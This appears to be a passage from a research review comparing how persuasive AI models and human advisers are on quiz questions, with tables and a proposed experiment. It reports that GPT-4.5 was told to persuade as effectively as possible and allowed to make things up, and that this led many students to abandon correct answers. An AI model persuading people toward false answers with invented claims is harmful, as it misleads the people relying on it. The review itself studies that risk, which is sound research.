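GPT-5 was more persuasive, but people seem to have learned less from it. The difference between the two gains could be due to chance, because the test of whether truth mattered more for human advisers than for GPT-5 was not significant (p = 0.271). The bottom row is calculated from the other two and agrees with the paper's overall accuracy of 61%.

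If the difference is real, it may arise because people are worse than GPT-5 at defending wrong answers. The researchers assigned each human adviser an answer to argue for. When that answer was wrong, advisers succeeded in 26% of cases if they had originally chosen the right one, and in 43% if they had chosen the wrong one.

The adviser's perceived identity doesn't seem to have mattered much. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. Those participants were persuaded about as often as the ones who thought it was a person (51% and 47%, not necessarily in that order). Participants weren't randomly assigned these beliefs, but the result fits the small effects of labels on X-ray and hiring advice.

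### Comparing an argument with a bare answer

Neither comparison included advice without reasons, so they can't isolate the effect of an explanation. Jones and colleagues tested advice without reasons in another experiment, with 420 students. Some students discussed each question with GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, while others saw only a message stating the supposedly correct answer. The table is limited to the first four questions, students who received no feedback, and cases where the AI disagreed with them.

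| Switched to the AI's answer | Answer only | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 25% | 81% |
| AI wrong | 32% | 48% |

Conversation with the model made the students much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it also led them to accept more wrong answers. The model's arguments would therefore have looked harmful in a study that measured only overreliance and helpful in one that measured only accuracy.

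This was an exploratory analysis, and each student's adviser was either right on all four questions or wrong on all four. The labels also differed, with the bare answers attributed to "an experimental AI assistant" and the conversations to "an advisor". On the first question, the model was hardly more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong (65% against 59%), so the advantage appeared only on later questions.

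The last question was a harder test, because the researchers chose the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, 38–48% of students gave up their right answer after a conversation with the AI, compared with 16–19% after seeing only its answer.

By contrast, people's spoken explanations of financial questions didn't raise acceptance of wrong answers on average. But the speakers had a reason to be honest, whereas GPT-4.5 was told to persuade as effectively as possible and allowed to make things up, so we shouldn't attribute the difference to the speakers being human. It might have been smaller if the speakers and the AI had been equally honest.

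### How people use an adviser's record

The source may matter more for how people respond to an adviser's past mistakes. When Jones and colleagues gave participants feedback, GPT-5 persuaded them on the last question 90% of the time if it had been right on the first four questions, and 55% of the time if it had been right on only two. Human advisers persuaded them 51% and 45% of the time, respectively, and the difference between the two sources was significant.

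Liu and colleagues also found that people went along with Claude less often on later questions (60.5%, down from 72.6%) after they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference.

People may expect a machine to keep making the same kind of mistake, but this can't be the whole explanation, because half of the people with human advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiment thought they were talking to an AI. The researchers suggest that human advisers gained little from having been right before because they often lacked the knowledge to explain even a right answer well.

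The type of adviser seems to matter less when people are told how accurate the adviser is. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, compared advice from human experts, algorithms and systems that combine the two. People used all three more when the adviser's accuracy was stated, and they made more use of advisers with higher accuracy, whatever their type.

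Arguments were a poor substitute for this information. In two earlier experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 was either right or wrong on all of the first four questions. With feedback, it then persuaded 95% of people if it had been right and 61% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, so hearing it argue for four wrong answers had not made people more cautious.

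### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies independently varies the source, the presence of an explanation, whether the advice is right and whether people can check it. An experiment could do so by asking questions about a long rental contract, such as whether the tenant may keep a dog. Everyone would first answer alone, then receive a recommendation, which would be wrong half of the time. It would come with one of four things:

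- no explanation
- an empty explanation, such as "this answer follows from the contract"
- a fluent argument that doesn't identify the relevant clause
- an argument of the same length that quotes the clause in full, so that a careful reader can see whether it supports the answer

People and language models would write equal numbers of the arguments under the same instructions. The researchers would label each text at random as coming from a person or an AI, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing. Participants would read the same statement of accuracy for both sources and get no feedback until the end. The software would record whether they opened the contract. Before the experiment, a separate group would test how well each argument let people check the answer.

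The main accounts make different predictions about wrong advice, compared with wrong advice that has no explanation.

| | Empty explanation | Argument that quotes the clause | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic account, weak version | People accept more wrong advice if little is at stake | People accept less if they are motivated to check | None, if the shortcut is a general one |
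| Cost-benefit account | No change, unless the adviser seems more accurate | People accept less if checking becomes easy enough | None, if both advisers seem equally accurate |
| Verifiability | No improvement | People accept less | None |
| Vigilance fails with machines | People accept more from an AI than from a person | People catch fewer mistakes by an AI | Larger when there is an explanation |

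Whether people accept correct advice also matters, because the quoted clause might make them more suspicious of all advice. Varying the stakes too would double the number of groups.

The hardest effect to measure would be whether an explanation improves people's ability to tell right from wrong advice more when the advice comes from a person than from a machine. Suppose each participant saw five right and five wrong recommendations, and acceptance rates were near 50%. A standard error of 5 percentage points would then require about 160 people in each of the eight groups, or 1,280 in total. The number would probably be somewhat higher, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people for their main experiment, so a study of roughly this size is feasible.
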